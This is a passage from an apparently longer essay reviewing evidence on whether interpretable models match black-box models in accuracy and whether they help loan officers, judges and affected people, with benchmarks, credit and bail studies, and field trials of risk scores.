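*Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard methods on 20 datasets, ten with yes-or-no outcomes and ten with numerical ones. Five of the standard methods were black boxes: random forests, two versions of boosted trees and two neural networks. The researchers tuned each method's settings to each dataset, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on structured data.

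That wording allows for small losses, and an earlier study by much the same team gives an idea of their size. Zschech and colleagues compared models on 12 datasets. A black box had the best result on eight and an additive model on five, with one tie counted in both totals. For yes-or-no outcomes they used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that were correct with the share of real cases that the model caught. The best additive model was never more than 0.012 behind the best black box. But one of the additive models was a neural network that mixes several inputs into each curve, and the team found its curves hard to interpret. Without that network, the largest gap is 0.018.

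The gaps were sometimes wider for numerical outcomes. In predicting hourly bike rentals, the typical error was 0.060 for the best additive model and 0.041 for boosted trees. An error almost 50% larger would matter to anyone supplying the bikes, though Zschech and colleagues call the difference marginal. They left most methods at their default settings, so their study is a weaker test than the one by Kruschel and colleagues.

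Other comparisons mostly agree. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared models on ten datasets from fields such as criminal justice and finance, and the best additive models matched the black boxes on average AUC. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better.

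*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a new additive model on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. Without tuning, the model ranked 7th of 32 methods on yes-or-no outcomes and 11th of 29 on numerical ones. This is a good result, but the model includes every pair of inputs, so with 20 inputs a reader would have to study 20 curves and 190 colored maps. An explainable boosting machine keeps only the few most useful pairs.

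### When new cases differ from the old ones

A lender's next applicants may not resemble its past ones. To simulate this, Dimitriadis and colleagues used a program to cut a region out of each dataset, so the models trained without any cases like those in the test. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

The researchers' additive model lost less accuracy than boosted trees on 18 of 22 datasets. Its average advantage was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of that. The median was 0.12, which is still substantial. The researchers think smooth curves extend more sensibly into a region without data.

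All 22 datasets had numerical outcomes, such as house prices, so the result may not carry over to yes-or-no outcomes such as loan default or arrest. The test also kept the relation between inputs and outcome fixed, whereas in a recession people with the same income and debts default more often. A smooth curve fitted to earlier years would then be as out of date as a black box fitted to the same years.

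### Choosing among readable models

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues believe their paper *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (January 2026) is the largest comparison of interpretable methods so far. They tested nine methods on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and seven on 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Their total of 16 methods counts four twice because those four can handle both kinds of outcome. They tuned each method but included no black boxes, so the study can't measure how much accuracy a developer gives up for readability. It is more useful to someone who has already decided on a readable model and has to choose which kind.

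For numerical outcomes, explainable boosting machines ranked first. For yes-or-no outcomes, which matter more in lending and bail, they had only a slight advantage, and the results of most other methods overlapped. The researchers could not predict the best method from a dataset's size, balance or other general features, so a developer should try several types of model and may find that a short one is nearly as accurate.

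For example, a program that searches for the best small decision tree was slightly less accurate than the ordinary method, but its trees had far fewer branches. The search took about 100 times as long to run, but a few extra minutes or hours of computing matter little for a model used to decide thousands of bail cases.

### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons leave out the strongest new black boxes, which are tabular foundation models. Each is a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial tables. When a user gives it a table of past cases with their outcomes and a new case, it predicts the new case's outcome without further training. The first version of TabPFN, which began this approach, could use only about 1,000 past cases. Another model, TabICL, can use up to 500,000.

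Researchers compare such models on large public collections of datasets. *TabArena* (2025) describes a "living" benchmark, meant to change as new methods appear. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* reports results on a light version of it and on three other collections. These are some of the average accuracies:

| Method | CC-18 (69 datasets) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
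|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 87.2% | 88.0% | 83.0% | 83.9% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 84.9% | 86.6% | 79.9% | 82.4% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 84.0% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 82.5% |
| Logistic regression | 76.4% | 80.6% | 73.8% | 78.0% |

The explainable boosting machine roughly matches the boosted trees on two collections and trails them by one and two points on the others. It trails the foundation model by more, from 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression does much worse than all of them, so results for one interpretable method are a poor guide to how well the others perform.

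These figures probably overstate the gap for a large bank. The researchers gave each method at most 1,600 cases to learn from, and foundation models have their greatest advantage when data are scarce. They also used fixed settings instead of tuning each method for each dataset. Many TALENT tasks have more than two possible outcomes, unlike a decision to grant or refuse a loan. Still, anyone who claims today that readable models lose no accuracy on structured data should include a foundation model in the comparison.

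### Does a list of past cases explain a decision?

Some researchers are trying to make foundation models readable. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* introduces a method that fits a new linear formula for each person. The method trailed TabICLv2 by 1.1 points on average and beat CatBoost on 266 of 386 tests. But an input with a weight of zero in the formula can still affect the prediction. The lender might tell Dana, the invented loan applicant, that her debts had a weight of zero, although the foundation model had used them to choose which past borrowers to base her formula on.

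Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replaced the last step of TabICL with a weighted average of past outcomes. For a new applicant *x*, the prediction is

*w*₁*y*₁ + *w*₂*y*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*y*ₙ

where *y* is 1 for a past borrower who defaulted and 0 for one who repaid, and the weights *w* add up to 1. Borrowers whom the network treats as more similar to the applicant get more weight. On 55 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, three versions of this method were right 82.8 to 82.9 percent of the time, compared with 83.3 percent for the ordinary TabICL. The difference was not statistically significant.

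The list of cases can be very long, however. The most accurate versions spread the weight as widely as if about 29 percent of all past cases counted equally. For a lender with 10,000 past loans, that would mean about 2,900 borrowers. When the researchers limited each prediction to five past cases, accuracy fell to 81.3 percent, two points below TabICL's.

Even a list of five past borrowers explains only part of the decision. Suppose the lender shows Dana such a list, on which three of the five defaulted, and tells her that her risk is 60 percent. She can check that arithmetic, and she might object that one borrower had lost his job while she has kept hers. But a neural network chose the five, and neither she nor the lender can see how. She also cannot tell what she would have to change to be compared with safer borrowers.

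There is some evidence that the network's choices make sense. In a test on diabetes, the five past patients it selected were especially close to the new patient in blood glucose and body mass index, two major risk factors. The network was right for 75.3 percent of the 154 patients, compared with 68.8 percent for a method that picked the nearest records. Such a list could help a doctor compare cases. A US lender would still have to state the factors behind a refusal and protect the privacy of the borrowers on the list.

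A weighted list of cases is more transparent than an ordinary foundation model because the person can read the last step of the calculation. But it isn't interpretable in the way a points table is, because the step that determines who counts as similar is still a black box.

### Predicting who will default

In 2018 FICO invited researchers to build a black-box model from the records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit lines and to explain how it worked. Rudin's team at Duke decided that the data did not need a black box and entered an additive model that people could read directly. FICO gave the team a special award. First prize went to an IBM team that also entered a readable model, a short set of rules.

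Zschech and colleagues later used the same data. Their best additive model had an F1 score of 0.728, compared with 0.722 for the best black box and 0.718 for logistic regression. These differences are about as small as the variation between parts of the data, so the three models performed practically equally well.

But the challenge gave every team the same 23 inputs, which experts had already condensed from credit reports. A black box might gain more from raw records such as bank transactions, though a fair test would let the developers of the readable model search those records too.

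A complicated model can be called interpretable yet be much harder to read than logistic regression and perform no better. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes a neural network whose internal features are labelled with short rules. On a smaller dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, the network had an F1 score of 0.700, compared with 0.701 for logistic regression and 0.716 for boosted trees. A reader needs an average of 19 rules, each with about three conditions, to follow one decision. The program finds these rules after training, and they often describe only some of the cases that activate a feature.

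It did far worse on another of their datasets, on forest cover types, scoring 0.476 compared with 0.942 for boosted trees. Chance probably has much less influence on which trees grow on a slope than on whether a borrower repays, so the result fits the theory that noisy outcomes favor simple models.

Research on larger sets of loan records also suggests that complexity adds only a little accuracy. In a 2022 study of millions of US mortgages, Andreas Fuster and three coauthors found that a random forest's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of a logistic regression using the same information. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), Baesens, Goethals and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of defaults. The newest foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results without tuning. Their advantage was largest when there were few past loans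 or very few defaults, so a lender starting a new product may have the most to gain from them.

### What one point means for 100,000 applicants

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones. Whether the remaining difference in predictive power matters depends on how many decisions it changes.

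Suppose 100,000 people apply for a loan and the lender always follows its model. If the interpretable model was one percentage point less accurate than the black box in a test, it would make 1,000 more wrong decisions. This assumes that the applicants resemble the people in the test and that the lender uses the same cutoff as the test.

A gap of 0.01 in AUC usually changes fewer decisions. To calculate the number, suppose that 10,000 of the applicants would default and that the lender refuses the 20,000 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and repayers follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centers *d* standard deviations apart. Then

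AUC = Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. An AUC of 0.75 corresponds to *d* = 0.954, and an AUC of 0.76 to *d* = 0.999. The results are:

| | AUC 0.75 | AUC 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 4,954 | 5,106 |
| Defaulters accepted | 5,046 | 4,894 |
| Repayers refused | 15,046 | 14,894 |
| **Wrong decisions** | **20,092** | **19,788** |

The better model avoids 152 defaults and approves 152 more people who repay, so it makes 304 fewer mistakes. If 20,000 of the applicants would default instead of 10,000, it makes about 500 fewer. With 10,000 defaulters, either model would still be wrong about roughly 20,000 people. Lending to everyone would produce only 10,000 wrong decisions, but all of them would be defaults, which usually cost a lender more than rejecting someone who would have repaid.

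Defenders of black boxes are right to count the three hundred people as a real loss. A readable model could make up for that loss if applicants used it to find and correct mistakes in their records that would have changed at least as many decisions. Benchmarks cannot measure this benefit because they use the records without correcting them.

### Two facts and a crowd against COMPAS

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than untrained people. They drew 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data and wrote a short description of each, with sex, age, current charge and criminal record. Participants recruited online each read 50 descriptions and predicted whether the person would be arrested again within two years. After each answer, they learned whether they were right.

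The average participant was right 62 percent of the time. When Dressel and Farid took the majority view of the 20 people who had read each description, accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants. They also fitted a logistic regression with only two inputs, age and number of prior convictions, which was right about 67 percent of the time.

Defenders of COMPAS replied that the study was less damaging than it looked. equivant pointed out that the risk score has six inputs, so the study was wrong to compare two facts with 137. It also argued that the study's AUC of 0.70 confirmed that COMPAS predicts well. Alexander Holsinger and seven coauthors stressed that COMPAS had beaten the typical individual and that only a group of 20 had matched it. This is a fair objection to the study's claim about people, because a judge decides alone. Later experiments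 by Lin and colleagues support it.

None of the replies explains away the result of the two-input regression. But comparing it with COMPAS is a weak test of whether complexity helps, because COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple formula, and the regression, like CORELS, was trained on Broward County's records while COMPAS was not. A more relevant comparison in the study, which few people cite, gave two methods the same seven inputs and the same cases. Logistic regression was right 67 percent of the time and a more flexible method that can follow curved patterns was right 65 percent of the time, so the extra flexibility brought no gain for this outcome and these inputs.

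### Predicting children's lives

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and more than 100 coauthors described in 2020, was an unusually good test of what complex methods can do. Researchers had followed several thousand American families since the birth of a child. The organizers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth year. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The organizers then scored the predictions on cases the teams had not seen.

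The best predictions had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Typical error is proportional to √(1 − R²), so an R² of 0.2 makes it only about 11 percent smaller than it would be if one guessed the average for everybody. For the other four outcomes, the reduction is less than 3 percent.

The organizers also fitted a regression with four inputs: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best of the 160 entries did only slightly better than this regression. Many teams worked on the problem with different methods, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the small gap. But the sample was fairly small, and a government with records on millions of families might get more from a complex model.

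Most benchmarks count a model as interpretable because of its form. Andrew Bell and three coauthors (2022) instead measured how well people understood each model in two public-policy tasks. They found no direct trade-off between that understanding and accuracy.

### Résumés and interviews

Benchmarks on tabular data provide little evidence about hiring tools that read text. Eightfold compared its own model with general-purpose language models, but it included no interpretable model and measured employers' interest, not job performance.

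A field experiment published in 2025 comes closer to measuring real results. Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, and retention after 30 days was 17 percent higher. This is good evidence that an AI agent can gather useful information, but it does not show that an AI score should decide who gets the job.

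Language models also appear to reward things unrelated to the job. Jiannan Xu and two coauthors (2025) found that models tend to choose résumés they wrote over résumés written by people. In simulations of 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. A points table that counted years of experience and required certificates would not have this fault, but it might miss an applicant who describes the right skills in unusual words.

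Employers have readable methods that work fairly well. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers with a fixed guide. In 2022, Paul Sackett and his colleagues estimated that these scores have an average correlation of 0.42 with job performance, the highest of the common selection methods they reviewed. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and others found that using a formula to combine test and interview results predicted performance better than an expert's overall judgment of the same information, with a correlation of 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the expert.

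Those methods need a person to conduct and score each interview, which is expensive with several hundred applicants. No published trial seems to have shown a readable model matching a language model at sorting résumés by later job performance. One promising compromise would let a language model extract a few facts from each résumé and leave the scoring to a published points table. The extraction would still be a black box, but applicants could see and correct errors in the extracted facts, such as two years of experience recorded instead of five.

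### What a fair test would need

For a particular use, such as one bank's personal loans, developers could run their own test to settle which kind of model is more accurate. One team would build the best black box it could, including a foundation model, and another would build the best interpretable model. Both would have the same raw data, time and computing power. They would also share any useful new inputs or data errors they found, so that nobody mistook the effect of better data for that of a better model.

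Few published comparisons come close to this. Kruschel and colleagues tuned both kinds of model and gave them the same inputs, but they used fixed datasets, so nobody could use an interpretable model to improve the data. In the comparisons with COMPAS, the models had different inputs and training data.

The bank should keep its most recent loans for the final test, because a model is always used on later applicants than those it was trained on. If the two models give different predictions for 10 percent of applicants, the bank needs about 7,800 test cases for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true accuracy gap of one percentage point. The German credit dataset, with 1,000 people, is much too small for that.

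Before anyone sees the results, the bank or its regulator should decide how large a gap in accuracy would justify a black box. They should state that gap as the number of people wrongly refused and the number of extra defaults at the cutoff the bank will actually use. The test should report those numbers separately for each group of applicants. It should also include some applicants whom the bank would normally refuse but has approved at random.

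## Whether interpretable models help the people who use them and are judged by them

Accuracy tests compare models' outputs, but often a judge or loan officer sees the output and then makes the decision. Supporters of interpretable models hope that these officials will understand a readable model better and make better decisions with it, and that the person affected will be able to contest the result. Experiments support the hope about understanding, at least for very short models. Field trials in courts give little sign that readable scores improve decisions, and most of the evidence on whether readable models help people contest results is indirect.

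### Guessing what a model will predict

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 paid online participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two inputs, bathrooms and square feet, or eight. Half the participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and half saw only the predicted price. Both versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

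The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom had no model. The rest guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the two-input model with its weights guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight weights guessed worst, behind even people who saw no weights. This supports Rudin's description of an interpretable model as one that fits on an index card, and it counts against calling a model readable just because people can see every part of it.

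These experiments compared showing people a model's weights with giving them no explanation, but a lender using a black box would normally add an after-the-fact explanation. Andrew Bell and his coauthors compared interpretable models with explained black boxes in their two public-policy tasks, and people found them about equally easy to understand.

A more convincing test would give defense lawyers and loan officers real case files. One group would see a points table, and the other an equally accurate black box with feature attributions. Everyone would predict the score for each file and say how it would change if one recorded fact were corrected, which is what Glenn Rodríguez needed to know about his COMPAS score. If the group with the points table gave clearly better answers, the claim that interpretable models are easier to understand would hold for people who work with these scores.

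### The apartment with three bathrooms

In the apartment experiments, the short, visible model was easier to understand than the eight-input black box, but people followed it no more closely. They should have followed it more, because on ordinary apartments it was more accurate than they were. People did much better with a model than without one, but got no further benefit from seeing how it worked.

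The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its predicted price far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to that inflated price than people who saw a black box. The result was the same in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels.

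This effect did not appear in the third experiment, where 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, visible weights again made participants worse at correcting the mistake, but the difference between the groups essentially disappeared when an on-screen warning pointed out the odd combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. If so, a court could avoid much of the harm by having judges read the file and form a view before they see the score.

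The researchers had found the model's weak point by reading its weights. The model gave bathrooms a large weight regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they knew which apartment it would get wrong. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule were also examining a model rather than deciding one case after another. Readability may therefore help the people who check a model before its release more than the people who use it every day.

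Unlike judges, online participants pricing apartments risk nothing by being wrong, have no training, and see a dozen cases in one sitting. A judge might examine a strange score more carefully, or have less time for it. Still, the experiments refute the assumption that showing people how a model works automatically helps them catch its mistakes.

### When reasons persuade too well

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews how researchers measure people's use of AI advice. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A reason that merely makes advice more persuasive will reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

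In an experiment reported in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), participants judged whether a tutor had praised a student appropriately, with suggestions from an AI system. Adding written reasons to the suggestions made participants more likely to accept correct ones and less likely to reject incorrect ones. Novices over-relied on the AI more than experts did, but they were also more accurate overall because the AI was right 80 percent of the time. In most conditions, participants using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

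Giving reasons for a model's advice can make people's decisions more accurate while also increasing their over-reliance on the model. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gives a loan officer yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them. When the system gives no reasons, she accepts 60 of the 80 correct suggestions and rejects 12 of the 20 incorrect ones, so she decides 72 cases correctly. When it gives reasons, she accepts 68 of the correct suggestions but rejects only 8 of the incorrect ones, so she decides 76 correctly. The lender is better off, but she catches fewer of the model's mistakes, and catching them is the usual argument for having a human in the process.

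In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations similarly made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Professionals seem to be susceptible too. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients from short case descriptions. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Adding heat maps that showed what influenced the model's output reduced the loss only to about 9 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

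Some results are more favorable. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced people's over-reliance on AI in hard maze puzzles when they made the answer much quicker to check. A points table makes some mistakes quick to find. An officer at Dana's first lender can see that the table counted a missed payment and look it up in a few seconds, but she can't check as quickly whether two points is a sensible penalty for it.

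*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an earlier study in which people tried to spot deceptive texts. Every type of explanation improved their decisions, including heat maps that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting carries no information about the model, so at least some of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a greater willingness to follow good advice.

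The content of the explanation may also matter. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made mock parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus explanations based on a definition of fairness. The explanations made the decisions fairer. The sample was small and the decisions had no real consequences, but the result suggests that officials may benefit more from an explanation designed for a particular problem than from a general view of the model.

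### Kentucky's judges return to their habits

Courts have used readable scores for years, so researchers can study what judges do with them. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score, based on a short checklist, when setting bail. The law also made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores. Judges could override this default by giving a reason, and they did so more often than not.

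Megan Stevenson studied the effects in 2018 using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges at first made substantial changes to how they set bail, but the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly. Over the next few years the judges drifted back toward their old practices. Missed court dates and new arrests before trial rose a little. Once Stevenson accounted for different trends across the state's regions, the score had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

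This was a comparison over time, so other changes in Kentucky's courts could have influenced the results. The law also introduced the score and the presumption of release together, so nobody can tell from these records whether judges responded to the score, the presumption, or being able to see how the points added up.

### Two randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment

Dane County, Wisconsin, provides better evidence. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court made the PSA available in a random half of first hearings. This is the field experiment in which an early analysis found that the score had little overall effect. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results. Court officials called commissioners chose between release on a signature and cash bail. According to *Experimental Evaluation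 of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, they always had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defense about the arrested person's job and family.

PBS Wisconsin reported on a bail hearing where the prosecution asked for $300 and the defense asked for release on a signature. The official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

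The score shifted decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with a high score of 5 for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the score was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference. The score made no significant difference to new crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or racial fairness.

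*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests from a trial that the same research program ran in four Utah counties. Judges there made the initial decision from a file, without a hearing. When they received the PSA, the report also listed the past events behind the person's result on each factor, so the judges could check how the score was reached.

The table compares the two trials. The first two Dane County rows come from interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The Utah figures are calculated from the counts and rates that Imai and colleagues report.

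| | Dane County, no score | Dane County, score shown | Utah, no score | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30% | 24% | 58% | 52% |
| Release without cash bail | 75% | 74% | 18% | 24% |
| New criminal activity | 27% | 28% | 16% | 17% |

In both places, officials who saw the score still often departed from its recommendation. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA. When it recommended release, they required cash bail about 72 percent of the time if they could see the recommendation and about 80 percent if they could not. Showing judges the score therefore led to more releases without bail, and the rise of about one percentage point in new crime is small enough to be chance. Whether this made their decisions better depends partly on values. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of cash bail, the more often decisions made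 with the score rated better than those made without it.

Judges in New York City also often depart from an assessment's recommendations. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment recommended release without conditions in 88 percent of them. Judges followed such recommendations about half the time in nonviolent felony cases and less than a third of the time in violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). The assessment predicts only whether a person will return to court, so a judge who fears the person will commit a violent crime may set it aside.

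An official who departs from a score may be right. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the PSA did not make their decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them worse, with cash bail imposed on more people who would have stayed out of trouble. In the New York bail study, by contrast, a black box seemed to outperform judges, but that model was trained on New York's own cases, while the PSA was developed outside Dane County.

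### Why the trials cannot settle the question of readability

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of effect on crime. The PSA separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in Dane County, where the share who missed court rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. Bail also seemed to have little effect on behavior, since they estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay. So even a perfect score could have lowered the rate of new crime by at most about five percentage points, and by less if commissioners were already requiring bail from some of those people.

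Advancing Pretrial, which promotes the PSA, summarizes the research more favorably, reporting that most studies of courts adopting the PSA associate it with more releases and no increase in missed court dates or new arrests. But those courts usually made other improvements at the same time, so the studies are weaker evidence about the score than the randomized trials. A trial's result also depends on which judges take part. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate how estimates change when judges respond more or less readily to a score.

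More importantly for the dispute over black boxes, both trials compared a readable score with no score. A secret formula that produced the same numbers and recommendations might have had the same effect on the officials. The commissioner who followed the PSA in a close call, for example, needed to know only what it recommended, not how it was calculated.

To isolate the effect of readability, a court could show every judge the same score and recommendation, and add the nine facts and their points in a random half of cases. Clerks who did not know which version the judge had seen would later recheck a sample of the criminal records. The court could then count how often judges had noticed a wrong entry, and how often they had departed from the score when the corrected record justified it. It would learn more from those counts than from rearrests, which bail decisions barely affect. A second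 experiment could plant errors in mock cases, which no court should do in real files, and could also test a black box with after-the-fact explanations.

### What people can do with the reasons they receive

Research on people judged by automated systems often uses invented decisions. In *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024), 165 online workers read explanations of made-up loan and employment predictions. In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), volunteers played loan applicants and received anything from no explanation to one they could question. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) compares six styles of explanation and concludes that the styles people value depend on the situation and the person. Such studies can help a lender write a clearer notice, but they cannot show whether a refused applicant would find an error and get the loan, because the participants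 have no real records to correct.

The US Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012 on 1,001 consumers who checked their credit reports with a researcher's help, though their scores came from a secret formula. About 26 percent found and disputed an error that might affect their score. Roughly four in five of them got some change to their report, and 13 percent of all participants got a different score. About 5 percent moved into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan.

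These consumers succeeded without seeing FICO's weights. They could read their data, someone had to answer their dispute, and FICO recalculated their scores. Rodríguez had only the first of these advantages. When inputs are wrong, a right to recalculation may help as much as a readable model, though applicants without a researcher's help would probably find fewer errors.

Correcting the inputs doesn't expose a wrong rule. In 2016 Arkansas began using a rule-based program to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received, and many lost hours. Once lawyers and an expert could examine the rules, they found that the program did not count cerebral palsy properly, a mistake that affected hundreds of people. The case shows that access to readable rules can expose such mistakes. However, it took a lawsuit, and the judge who stopped the program in 2018 did so because the state had not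 given the public proper notice before adopting it.

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how to help people meet a model's requirements much more than how to help them dispute its decisions. Dana can meet her first lender's requirements by paying off $1,500. To dispute the decision, she could argue that the lender should not count a payment she missed while in the hospital. She can see from the points table which line to challenge, but the lender still has to be willing, or legally obliged, to listen.

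When a human official makes the decision, *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* notes, the person being judged must also understand how the official used the model's recommendation. A Utah defendant could recalculate every point of a PSA score that favored release and still not know why the judge required bail. The same paper observes that some information, such as a statement of how uncertain the model was, can help someone contest a decision without explaining it. The owner of a black-box model can provide such a statement too.

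In Dane County, defense lawyers received the PSA whenever the commissioner did, and their clients spent no fewer days in jail. This is some evidence that a readable score alone doesn't strengthen the defense much. But the outcomes Griffin and colleagues list don't include whether lawyers disputed a score or succeeded in doing so, and many lawyers may never have tried.

None of these studies compares how often people successfully contest decisions made by interpretable models and by explained ones. A lender could test this by building a points table and an equally accurate black box and assigning applications to them at random. Applicants refused by the table would receive it with their own points filled in, while those refused by the black box would receive the principal reasons and a counterfactual that the lender had confirmed by rerunning the model. Both groups would have the same access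 to their data and the same right to a review.

The lender would record how many people corrected an error, appealed and got the loan, and whether those borrowers later repaid. If 2 percent of refused applicants succeeded with the explained black box and 3 percent with the table, the lender would need about 3,800 refusals in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A large bank could collect that many quickly. The lender should also interview a sample of those who did nothing, since some will have understood and accepted the reasons and others will have given up.
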